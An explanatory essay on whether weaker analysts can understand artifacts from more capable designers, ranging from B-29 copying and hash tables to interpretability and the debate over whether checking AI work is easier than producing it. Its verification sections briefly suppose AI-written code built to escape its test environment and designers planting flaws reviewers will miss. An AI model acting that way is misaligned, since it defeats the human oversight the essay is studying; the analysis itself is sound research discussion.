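# Can weaker analysts reverse engineer artifacts built by far more capable designers?

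## What the question asks and what counts as success

Reverse engineering means studying a made thing to work out what it does, how it does it or why someone made it that way. Repair shops do it to valves that nobody sells any more, and armies do it to captured weapons. During the Second World War, Soviet engineers took apart an American B-29 bomber, and the Allies did the same with the German V-2 rocket. Usually the analysts are about as capable as the designers. For example, engineers who open up another firm's product could have designed something like it themselves.

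The harder case is when the analyst could not have produced the artifact. This now matters in practice because AI systems produce chip layouts, programs and proofs that people would not have come up with, and because nobody designed the AI systems themselves piece by piece. Anyone who has to rely on such things, or keep them in check, is studying the work of a more capable designer. The designer is whoever or whatever produced the artifact, including an AI system or a training process. The analyst is the person trying to understand the artifact without having been able to produce it. The artifact may be a machine, a material, a cipher, a program, a proof or a trained network.

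### Definitions from engineering and law

*Un-Building Blocks* (Garcia, 2015), a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compares eight definitions of reverse engineering and finds no consensus. One of the oldest, from M. G. Rekoff in 1985, describes it as drawing up specifications for a piece of hardware, mainly by analyzing and measuring specimens. The person doing this is not one of the original designers, and the usual goal is to reproduce the hardware.

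Software engineers emphasize describing a system rather than specifying how to build it. Chikofsky and Cross's *Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery* proposed what became the standard vocabulary in 1990. Forward engineering moves from "high-level abstractions" down to a physical implementation, in the wording reproduced by Humboldt University of Berlin's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*. In reverse engineering, the analyst identifies a system's components and how they relate, then describes the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction, without changing it. *Reverse engineering*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, adds that the goal is to understand the artifact, not to copy it. Success for Chikofsky and Cross is therefore a description, whereas for Rekoff it is something a workshop could build from, and an analyst can achieve either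 without the other.

Lawyers care more about where the knowledge came from. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from the American Bar Association's handbook on economic espionage, describes an observer who works out how an item functions by examining it, without access to plans. The federal trade secret statute in the U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery and espionage as improper means of getting a secret, and expressly excludes reverse engineering.

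The legal distinction also helps in judging evidence. A stolen blueprint contains the designer's tolerances and often the designer's reasons, so success with one shows little about what an analyst can learn from the artifact alone. Real cases seldom involve only the artifact, though. Garcia's definition allows for "other available evidence", such as user manuals, and in some famous efforts the analysts worked from photographs. For each case, we need to check what else the analysts had.

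### Five levels of success

Judging a historical case requires more specific questions than whether the analysts worked the artifact out. Garcia asks separately about its purpose, behavior, working principle, contents and manufacture. For judging whether weaker analysts can cope with a stronger designer, it is more useful to ask what the analysts could do at the end that they could not do at the start. Five achievements are worth distinguishing.

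1. Identifying the function: saying what the artifact does or is for.
2. Countering it: disabling it, evading it or defending against it.
3. Copying it: making another thing that does the same job.
4. Verifying a stated property: establishing that one particular claim about it is true.
5. Explaining why it works: giving an account of the mechanism good enough to predict what the artifact will do in conditions nobody has tried.

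Suppose a clockmaker in 1850 gets a solar-powered pocket calculator. He might need an afternoon of pressing keys to learn that it does arithmetic. Once he notices that the display fades when his thumb covers the dark strip at the top, he can counter the calculator within a minute, though he has no idea why the display fades. If the calculator belonged to a competitor across town, he could know exactly what it does and still have no way to counter it.

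Whether an attempt at copying succeeds depends on what counts as a copy. Rekoff distinguished a clone, which reproduces the original part, from a surrogate, which can replace the original but works on a different principle, as when a transistor replaces a vacuum tube. The clockmaker could not make a clone of the calculator. He might well build a surrogate that adds using gears, but this would teach him nothing about the calculator.

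Suppose he has to verify that the calculator correctly adds any two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs (10,000 × 10,000), so at ten seconds a sum, including his own working, a complete check would take more than thirty years of nonstop work. He could instead test 3,000 pairs chosen at random, which would take about eight hours. If he found no mistakes, he could be about 95 percent confident that the calculator gets fewer than one pair in a thousand wrong, because a calculator with an error rate of one in a thousand would pass that test only about 5 percent of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000 is roughly 0.05). But the test would almost certainly miss a wrong answer that the designer had planted for one chosen pair. Checking a given answer is often easier than producing one, which computer scientists call the difference between verification and generation, but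 checking can still take a lot of work.

He gets stuck when he tries to explain how the calculator works. Inside the case he finds a board and a small black chip with no moving parts. His trade has a good method for studying unfamiliar mechanisms, which is to remove one part, run the mechanism again, and see what has changed. Garcia calls this "subtract and operate" and thinks it is of little use beyond the simplest machines, because it misses functions that arise only from several parts acting together and doesn't account for backup parts. The method works even less well on the calculator, because everything stops when he removes the chip. The physics he would need to explain the chip won't be developed for most of a century.

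So the five achievements have no fixed order. A boatbuilder who takes a mold directly from a rival's finished hull has copied it, flaws included, without learning why the shape is fast. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, treat hull molding as a case where copying became so cheap that restricting it may make economic sense. A firm can also understand a product quite well and still be unable to make it. Samuelson and Scotchmer describe how, in ordinary manufacturing, a competitor first analyzes the product and then enters a separate implementation stage, in which it builds prototypes and retools factories. At that stage it may discover that it missed some necessary know-how and have to go back to the analysis.

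### What "more capable" can mean

Garcia sorts cases by how technologically advanced the designer is relative to the analyst. Normally the two are level. Sometimes the designer is behind, as with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device that modern scholars have been decoding. Sometimes the designer is ahead, as when an engineer from a pre-technological tribe studies an iPhone or a human engineer studies a crashed alien spacecraft. Garcia finds that the technical literature hardly addresses cases where the designer is ahead, though science fiction often does.

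A single scale from behind to ahead, however, hides differences in what the analyst lacks. Garcia quotes a remark from Jean F. Brennan's *The Elegant Solution* that an electrical engineer of the early twentieth century would find a modern transistor far more mystifying than Imhotep, the architect of ancient Egypt, would find the Empire State Building. Imhotep could not have made the steel, but he knew about loads, walls and floors, and someone could have explained the rest to him. He mostly faces a production gap, meaning that the analyst can follow the design but lacks the materials, tools or skills to make it. The engineer has a laboratory and good instruments but faces a concept gap, because the device depends on a theory that he does not have.

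Production gaps often involve process knowledge, the details of how a product was made that can't be seen in the finished product. Samuelson and Scotchmer observe that much of this know-how stays in the factory when manufactured goods go to market. Software and chips contain more of it.

Analysts may also lack information because the specimen is broken, incomplete or inaccessible, or because the designer has taken steps to hide what it does. Garcia imagines two analysts with the same model of scientific calculator. One has a single unit with a broken screen and no batteries, and the other has a case of a hundred new ones with their manuals. The first analyst has a much harder job even though the design is identical. Missing information can hold analysts back even when they know more than the designer. Modern scholars know more about astronomy and gears than the maker of the Antikythera mechanism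 did, but they have to work from corroded fragments and X-ray images, and they were still studying it in 2015, more than a century after divers brought the pieces up.

Another gap is size. An electrical engineer may be familiar with every type of part in a city's power grid, but no single engineer could trace all the parts. Size is, at least in principle, the easiest gap to reduce, since more people, more time and better tools all help. It is much less clear that they reduce a concept gap.

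Most analysts in the historical record were behind in only one or two of these respects. The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 worked from the same aerodynamics as the Americans but had trouble with materials and manufacture. The hypothetical clockmaker is behind in concepts, production and size at once. Because the historical record consists largely of single gaps, it is good evidence about each gap but rather weak evidence about what happens when they coincide.

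### Two kinds of AI artifact

AI gives analysts two different kinds of object to study. One is what an AI system produces. At Princeton, Kaushik Sengupta's group uses AI to lay out wireless chips, starting from the performance the chip must have and working backward to a circuit. According to Princeton University (2025), the resulting layouts often defy intuition and outperform conventional ones. *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, in the trade magazine The Engineer, quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." By the five measures above, this is a partial success. People know what the chip is for because they wrote the requirement, and they can manufacture it and measure whether it performs as specified, but they lack an explanation of how it works.

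The other object is the AI system itself. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Text or an image goes in as numbers, and the network multiplies and adds these using its weights, applies a simple rule to each result, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces an answer. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far off its answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers write that program and choose the examples, but they do not choose the weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) attributes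 what networks can do to "emergent complexity rather than explicit design".

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes internally, and its mechanistic branch is explicitly a kind of reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same three steps as for an engine or a piece of software: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. An engine is easy to take apart because its parts are bolted together, and Rekoff's method assumed that hardware comes as a hierarchy of systems, subsystems and assemblies. A network also has visible units, its artificial neurons, but researchers found that single neurons tend to respond to several different kinds of features, so neurons are often the wrong parts to break it into.

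The legal writer James Pooley, whom Samuelson and Scotchmer quote, called reverse engineering "discovery, albeit of a path already taken". A person or team once understood the design of the B-29's engines, so a description that humans can follow must have existed. Nobody worked out a trained network's weights by hand, so we can't assume that such a description exists for them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as resting on a belief that one does exist and that careful work can uncover it. Researchers have found interpretable mechanisms in large models, which gives the belief some support but doesn't establish how much of a network such mechanisms cover.

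The gaps are also in unusual places. Anyone who has a network's file can easily copy it. Analysts who hold the weights can read every one of them and rerun any computation, so they lack little information, but outsiders who can only send in questions have much less to work with. Size is an enormous obstacle, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem. There may also be a concept gap. Sharkey and colleagues argue that when an AI outperforms human-designed tools in some science, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know.

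Researchers disagree about what counts as explaining a network. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* holds that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict a network's behavior or achieve some other practical goal. The two views are more similar than they first appear, because Sharkey and colleagues require the prediction to draw on knowledge of the mechanism, which rules out a lucky curve fit. That standard is demanding, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns of the distance between "seeing a feature and understanding the computation", because an analyst may find that a network represents information without knowing whether the network uses it.

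Success in understanding an AI's output does not carry over to understanding the network that produced it. A person can check a proof line by line without learning anything about the network that found it.

### What to ask of each case

A historical case helps answer the question only if we know who the analysts were, what they had to work with, which gap separated them from the designer, which of the five achievements they reached, how long they took, and what they missed. Time matters because a correct answer may be of little use if it comes after the weapon is obsolete or the software has done its damage.

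What the analysts missed is the hardest to establish, since they were unaware of it themselves. It usually comes out when the designer talks, an archive opens or a later analyst does better. The record is also thin. Garcia found little technical literature on actual military cases, and Samuelson and Scotchmer note that firms that reverse engineer a rival's product generally keep the findings as trade secrets. Failures are probably even less well documented, because analysts have little reason to write up a captured device they gave up on.

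## The case that analysing is easier than designing

On the optimistic view, even a much weaker analyst starts with advantages the designer never had. The designer has already found a design that works, and checking a proposed answer is usually easier than finding one. The analyst can also take the artifact apart, test it repeatedly, and spend years on it if necessary.

### The search is over

Someone designing a new kind of machine doesn't know whether it is possible, and may spend years on an approach that cannot work. An analyst with a working specimen at least knows that a solution exists and roughly what it looks like.

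Economic historians call a version of this idea the advantage of backwardness. It goes back to Alexander Gerschenkron's studies of how continental Europe and Russia industrialized after Britain. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a country that starts late takes a different path from the leader, and that its industry may grow at a different speed. A latecomer can borrow a large stock of inventions that other countries have already developed.

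Scholars of international relations apply the same reasoning to weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, set it out before criticizing it. An imitator avoids the innovator's research costs and mistakes, and can spend the savings on improving the design. In 1905 the Japanese navy sailed mostly British-made warships. Japan bought foreign examples, analyzed and tested them exhaustively, and by 1912–13 could commission two battleships that surpassed their British counterparts in speed and tonnage. Gilli and Gilli accept that imitation worked then, but argue that it rarely does now because weapons have become so complex.

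Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues collected figures on the cost and time of imitating 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 percent of the time. The figures for 14 of the products are the innovators' estimates, because no imitator had appeared yet. The saving on intellectual work was probably larger, because the costs include building a plant and launching the product, which an imitator also has to do. But for about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. Because these firms were imitating their competitors, we can infer little from the averages about analysts who are far less capable than the designers.

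### Checking and finding

AI researchers make a similar argument, usually summarized as "evaluation is easier than generation." They care about it because people want to give AI systems difficult work, including research on making AI safe, and will then have to judge the results. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and confirming that general relativity fits the known observations is far easier than inventing it.

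*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), a defense of OpenAI's plans at the time, adds examples from sport, shopping and employment. Spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning, and people choose sensibly between smartphones they could not build. Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would still agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong.

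Arithmetic provides a cleaner example. Suppose someone claims that 55,409,243 is 6,997 times 7,919. Anyone who remembers long multiplication can check this in a couple of minutes. The obvious way to find the factors from 55,409,243 alone is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Since 6,997 is the 900th prime, the first 899 divisions fail. At a minute per division, the search takes fifteen hours.

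The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the result came from coordinating computing capacity, not from a new algorithm. Dividing by each prime in turn would have been hopeless, because there are more than 10^132 primes to try, so the computers used far better methods. Checking the answer only requires multiplying two 135-digit numbers. That takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which a clerk could do on paper in a week or two. RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number, is still out of reach for ordinary computers, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). If someone did produce its factors, the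 clerk would need only about five times as long to check them.

So a clerk with a pencil can verify work that took a large amount of computing power. But the same example also shows that reverse engineering can be harder than designing. Whoever made 55,409,243 only had to multiply two numbers, and recovering those numbers from the product is much harder. RSA encryption, which protects many online systems, depends on this difference. The designer multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from it. Leike grants that cryptography is an exception. For instance, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

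Checking was easy for the clerk because someone had given him an answer. An analyst with a captured device usually has to come up with the answer too, and can use the device only to test it.

### What P and NP do and do not show

Computer scientists have a precise version of the distinction. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 7,000?" is in NP, because the factor itself is the evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists believe they differ. If so, some problems have answers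 that are easy to check, but no fast method can solve those problems in every case.

This helps the optimists less than it might seem. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, we learn only that some of those solutions are hard to find. We don't learn how many of the questions that matter in practice have answers that are easy to check, and many formal problems don't seem to. A school can quickly check that a proposed timetable has no clashes, but there is no known quick way to check, in general, a claim that exactly 4,212 clash-free timetables exist, or that none exists. "This design has no hidden flaw" is also a claim that something doesn't exist.

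The classes also describe how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case, so they may be a poor guide to how hard a particular job is. A method that is fast in theory can be too slow to use, while a problem that is hard in general may be easy in the cases that come up in practice.

Factoring might turn out to be easy. Nobody has proved that it is hard, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not rule out a fast method, so no theorem could refute the rumors that spread in November 2026 that an AI lab had found one. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the rumors of a practical method. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the Anthropic paper behind some of the speculation concerned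 theoretical attacks on newer codes meant to withstand quantum computers, and that it left RSA intact.

### Testing and taking time

A designer has to get all the parts working together, often by a deadline. An analyst can study one part at a time and return to it later. Other people can help, and later generations can continue the work, as scholars have done with the Antikythera mechanism.

Christiano's examples rely heavily on this freedom to test. He thinks checking that someone has built a good quantum computer is clearly easier than building one, at least if the checker can run experiments on it. For software, he adds the conditions that the checker can use the program and that the programmer writes good tests and clearly explains what they did and why. An analyst with a captured weapon gets no such help from the designer, but someone supervising an AI system might, if the system is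 honest.

Testing an artifact can be dangerous. Leike considers code written by an AI system that people must review before running, because the code might be designed to break out of its test environment. He writes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than discovering a hidden flaw in it. But weaker analysts can't rewrite the code, because they couldn't have written it themselves.

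### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who also works on making AI systems do what people intend, thinks the optimists are generalizing from a biased sample. People who have spent a lot of time on P and NP have been thinking about problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. In ordinary life, too, people most readily outsource work they can easily check, so most familiar examples of outsourcing are of that kind.

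In his counterexample, producing an answer is trivial but checking one is impossible. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" and ends will do. The checker has to take any program and decide whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if it outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

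The programmer has the easier job because he can stick to constructions that he understands, whereas the checker has to deal with whatever arrives.

Analysis can also be difficult because the analyst doesn't know what to look for, as in Wentworth's everyday examples. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers his keyboard, flip-flops, refrigerator and other household purchases. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find defects that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't see these defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He and Christiano had previously argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow some of the room's air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it, which is easy to miss when standing in front of the cold end. In his essay, Leike similarly writes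 that nutritional supplements often don't contain the amounts on the label, and that buyers can't tell without expensive lab equipment.

Wentworth also imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app and getting back a large amount of code. He then has to check that it does what he wanted and has no security holes. Tools can prove such things mathematically, but someone must first specify exactly what the code should do, which Wentworth thinks is usually at least as much work as writing the code. Even the final result may not show whether someone did a good job. If a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, and it fails at its only launch, a worker may have no way of knowing whether his part caused the failure.

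### What survives the replies

Christiano's main reply is that people can reject work they can't check. Suppose a customer orders a program that halts, and the programmer sends one that searches through every possible proof in arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. The customer can't know whether it halts without knowing whether arithmetic is consistent, but he can send it back and ask for a simpler program. Christiano compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall and getting one that measures 6.0000001 inches. The customer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler.

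This reply considerably weakens the halting example. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it is often easy to show that a particular program halts, such as a loop that counts down from ten to zero. A customer can therefore accept only programs whose designer supplies an argument that they halt, much as mathematicians can ask for proofs that a machine can check.

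But the customer can only send back work that he knows he can't judge. Work that looks correct but has hidden flaws is a more serious danger. Even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the gap. A designer who wants to deceive reviewers can choose the flaws they are most likely to miss.

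Here Christiano relies on a second party to find the flaw, since confirming a flaw is much easier than finding one. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a bug in a large program. If someone names the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, a programmer can check it. Christiano looked at some entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. In security, a person who claims to have found a hole can also prove it by attacking the system through it.

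Wentworth finds this only weakly reassuring, since people would rarely notice a flaw that was too hard to confirm. For example, he considers jury trials so unreliable that jurors must sometimes fail to follow a lawyer who has correctly identified a flaw in the other side's case. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm and seeing how common they are. That would be a good test, but neither reports having run it.

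The household goods are a weaker argument against the optimists. As one participant in the debate pointed out, the optimists claim only that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A refrigerator with unnoticed defects is a counterexample only if building a better refrigerator would have been easier than finding the defects, and for almost any buyer it would not have been.

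Even if analysing is easier than designing, it may not be easy enough for a weaker analyst. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the effort of producing it, a reviewer can keep up with a designer who works ten times as fast, but not with one who works a hundred times as fast. Leike claims an advantage only for people with AI assistance over "similarly smart AI generators". Whether such assistance can make up for a larger gap is a separate, experimental question.

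How much certainty the analyst needs matters just as much. Christiano points out that reviewers don't have to catch every fraud, because a meaningful chance of getting caught is enough to make delegation useful. Wentworth, answering critics in the discussion of his essay, said that he didn't need most properties to be hard to check, because people can't safely outsource the work of making a system safe if their survival depends on even one property they can't verify. The two positions are compatible, since Christiano's applies where people can tolerate and correct occasional mistakes, and Wentworth's applies where they get only one chance.

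I think a fairly modest version of the claim survives.

A weaker analyst can often check an answer with much less work than the designer needed to find it, as long as someone can state exactly what counts as correct and the analyst can reject anything they can't check. People who commission work from an AI system can insist on both conditions if they are willing to go without some of the results. An army that captures an enemy radar can't demand a simpler design, so it has to analyse the one it has. Of the five achievements, the claim covers only verifying a stated property. To explain how an artifact works, someone must first think of an explanation for the analyst to test.

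## The case that analysts lack the ideas they would need

Pessimists think that an analyst who lacks the designer's central idea may never come up with the right explanation, and that collecting more data doesn't help much if the analyst doesn't know what to look for.

A dialogue published online in 2024 by a writer called TsviBT develops this argument in detail. In it, explorers in the ruins of an alien civilization find a working computer. They recognize it as a computer from the wires and the arrays of capacitors that hold or lose their charge, and they can read its memory while it runs. The patterns have some order, but the program organizes its data in a way that people could understand but no human has ever thought of.

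The dialogue makes the problem easier to think about by introducing Green, a character who faces an ordinary human computer. The computer runs a program that uses a hash table, and Green has never heard of hash tables or anything like them. The reader has to find advice that would help both Green and the explorers facing the alien computer. Explaining hash tables to Green is cheating, because nobody could explain the equivalent alien ideas to the explorers.

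### A hash table and its traces

A hash table stores records so that a computer can find any one of them without searching them all. The computer does some arithmetic on a record's name to work out where to put the record. Programmers call the arithmetic a hash function and the places buckets.

Suppose an office keeps the phone extensions of Ann, Bob, Eve and Sam in ten buckets, numbered 0 to 9. A hash function picks the bucket for each record by adding up the alphabet positions of the letters in the name and keeping the last digit. Ann gives 1 + 14 + 14 = 29, so her record goes in bucket 9. Eve (32) goes in bucket 2 and Sam (33) in bucket 3. Bob gives 2 + 15 + 2 = 19, so he collides with Ann in bucket 9. A common way to handle a collision is to store the memory address of Bob's record next to Ann's. To look up Bob, the computer calculates the 9 again, finds Ann in that bucket and follows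 the address to Bob, without checking Eve or Sam. This saves very little with four records, but with a million records spread over a million buckets, a search usually takes one or two comparisons, while searching a list would take about half a million on average.

Green sees only long rows of ones and zeros. The computer may put the table in a different part of memory each time the program starts, which changes the address that leads from Ann to Bob. That address looks like any other number. If someone enters Bob before Ann, the link runs the other way.

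Some programming languages, including Python, also pick a random number called a seed at startup and mix it into the hash function. Suppose the office's function multiplies the first letter's number by the seed before adding. The calculation above used a seed of 1. With a seed of 3, three of the four records move:

| Name | Bucket with seed 1 | Bucket with seed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 1 |
| Bob | 9 | 3 |
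| Eve | 2 | 2 |
| Sam | 3 | 1 |

Ann now shares a bucket with Sam. Green might have noticed on Monday that Ann's record led to Bob's. On Tuesday it no longer does, even though the extensions are the same and the program works as well as before. The rule that a record's name determines its place has not changed. Green could discover the rule by doing arithmetic on the names, but has no reason to try.

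Someone who knows about data structures is in a much better position. *Digging For Data Structures*, by Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, describes Laika, a program that automatically finds data structures in a snapshot of a computer's memory. Laika relies on almost all programs using data structures, so that their memory contains many copies of a few templates. Its success shows that raw memory can contain enough information to recover a good deal of structure. But Laika's designers already knew what data structures were and built the search around them, so this doesn't show that Green could do the same.

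### What Green could try

In the dialogue, Blue suggests strategies and Red usually finds them insufficient. Blue first proposes that Green look for correlations within the memory, or between the memory and the signals on the wires going in and out. Green could also run familiar programs and see whether they produce similar patterns. Red points out that in all these strategies Green tries to get the idea from the data, and keeps a new thought only if it soon improves predictions of the memory. This worked well for Michael Faraday, who could handle magnets and electric currents directly and learn how they behaved, but a hash table's traces are much more scrambled.

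Blue's other suggestions don't start from the data. Green could go through existing ideas, but in this story none of them is close enough. Trying combinations of known ideas would work eventually, but it might take a very long time. Green could also practice on easier mysteries or develop nearby areas of mathematics and hope something useful turns up. These suggestions are sensible but would apply to almost any hard problem.

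Red then hints that people never figure out the alien computer, but that by the year 3000 they have a name, "J-trees", for the data structure inside it. Blue eventually realizes that people must have invented J-trees themselves, presumably because they were working with computers and J-trees are useful for computing.

So the best advice is for Green to leave the mystery machine alone for a while and program another computer to be very useful to a large business or a scientific project. Sooner or later Green will need to find records quickly and may invent hash tables. The explorers should also try to do difficult things with their own computers. Red warns against making the advice too specific. Asking Green to speed up a slow calculation on a long list full of duplicates would nearly give the answer away.

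Blue notices a loophole in which Green lets an automatic search find a useful program, and the program might contain a hash table that Green knows nothing about. Developers who train neural networks are in a similar position. Red therefore wants more than a useful program or accurate predictions of the memory. Someone who understands hash tables should be able to build one from scratch, adapt the idea to another purpose, and explain it in a few paragraphs.

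Red is ultimately interested in how minds work, and thinks recordings of brain activity are as poor a source of new concepts as the computer's memory. Red's advice is that people instead study their own thinking while they try to think well, change how they do it and see what happens. This is harder to follow than the advice about computers, because a programmer soon finds out whether a program is useful, but it is much less clear how anyone would discover that a theory based on introspection is wrong. Red admits that phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the inside, had little success in the past century.

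The dialogue's argument about artifacts comes to this:

1. To explain an artifact, an analyst must think of the right explanation before testing it.
2. If the designer used an idea that the analyst lacks, the analyst can't readily think of the right explanation.
3. Low-level data from the artifact can rule out wrong explanations but does little to suggest the right one.

Conclusion: An analyst who lacks the idea is unlikely to explain the artifact in a reasonable time by studying its data.

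The words "in a reasonable time" matter because Red accepts that ordinary science would succeed in the very long run. The argument also rests on an imaginary case, although neuroscientists who tried their standard methods on a real microprocessor got discouraging results.

### Polanyi on machines

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made an older argument that supports the third premise. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) asks what someone could learn about a machine from a complete physical description, down to the position of every atom.

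One of his premises is that a machine's materials, the shapes of its parts and the way they fit together make it the particular object it is. The other is that the laws of physics and chemistry hold for all materials, shapes and arrangements. They apply equally to a working steam engine and to one whose boiler has burst. He concludes that nobody can tell from these laws alone that an object is a steam engine, or how one works. For that, people need what he calls its operational principles, which belong to engineering. A patent on a steam engine states such principles, so it covers engines of many sizes and materials, whereas a list of atoms describes only one engine.

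Sometimes even knowing the physical principle of a device is not enough to classify it. Two lamp manufacturers once disagreed about whether the newly invented sodium lamp was a "neon light" under an agreement between them. An important argument that it wasn't was that people use sodium lights to see other things, while neon lights are meant to be looked at. In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi (1968) writes that a machine's physical layout is "meaningless until we guess how the device works, and for what purpose".

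In *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't*, Agler discusses an objection to Polanyi from the philosopher Tihamér Margitay, who points out that industrial standards define nuts and bolts completely by their dimensions and chemical composition. Agler replies that Polanyi could deny that a bolt is a machine, or could fall back on the point that machines depend on human purposes. According to a summary printed with Polanyi's 1968 article, the philosopher Ernest Nagel made a more general objection in a debate about biology, arguing that physics may be able to explain a higher-level law even if the law uses terms that physics lacks.

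Nagel's point weakens the claim that physics can't fully explain machines, but analysts can ignore much of that debate. Someone with a full description of a steam engine and enough computing power could calculate that steam will push the piston and turn the wheel, but they would still have to pick out this fact from billions of facts about atoms and see why it matters. Polanyi gives a good reason to think that the analyst has to supply the principle, but he doesn't show that the analyst lacks it. The Soviet engineers who took apart the B-29, for example, already knew what an engine was for.

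### Plans that people cannot check by reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument about AI. His MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, last updated in 2025, is about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as people's), especially systems that surpass people. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could look at every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on laws of physics they don't know.

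An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a loop. The fluid evaporates in one part, taking heat from the room, and a compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hot enough to release that heat outside. A medieval metalworker could have followed a drawing of the pipes, but he wouldn't have learned from it how pressure affects a liquid's boiling point.

Yudkowsky expects people to be in the same position when they read the plans of a much more capable AI system. His argument has roughly these steps:

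1. Such a system considers options that people would not think of and uses facts that they don't know.
2. Its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand.
3. To judge a plan by reading it, people have to foresee its consequences.

Conclusion: People can't tell by reading such a plan whether its results will be good.

He adds that if people can fully follow a system's plans in advance, the system must be much weaker than they are in that area. He thinks that if a plan is powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, and people can't already carry it out, it must rely on something they don't know, so they can't make it safe by checking it first.

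The argument concludes too quickly that if people don't know a fact, they can't check it. The clerk in the factoring example didn't know the two primes, but he could multiply them once he had them. An AI system could likewise state the new fact that its plan depends on, and people could test that fact separately. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for plans that have many effects. To approve one, people need to know that nothing terrible will follow, and no single calculation can establish that.

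He also claims that the inner workings of AI systems are very likely so alien that little of them would translate into human terms, even if people could see them clearly. This is a conjecture about the size of the concept gap, and the interpretable mechanisms researchers have found in large models are some evidence against it.

### People find good ideas more than once

The hash table's history gives some grounds for optimism. Hans Peter Luhn, an inventor at IBM, described the method in an internal memo in early 1953. *Hans Peter Luhn and the birth of the hashing algorithm* (Stevens, 2018) explains it with a ten-digit phone number. Luhn added the digits in pairs and kept the last digit of each sum, so 314-159-2652 would go into a bucket labeled 45487.

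Around the same time, a group at IBM that included Gene Amdahl and Elaine McGraw used hashing in a program that translated instructions into machine code. When two records collided, their version put the second in the next free place. The Soviet computer scientist Andrey Ershov had the same idea independently. His work is better evidence of independent discovery, since people at one company may pick up ideas from each other.

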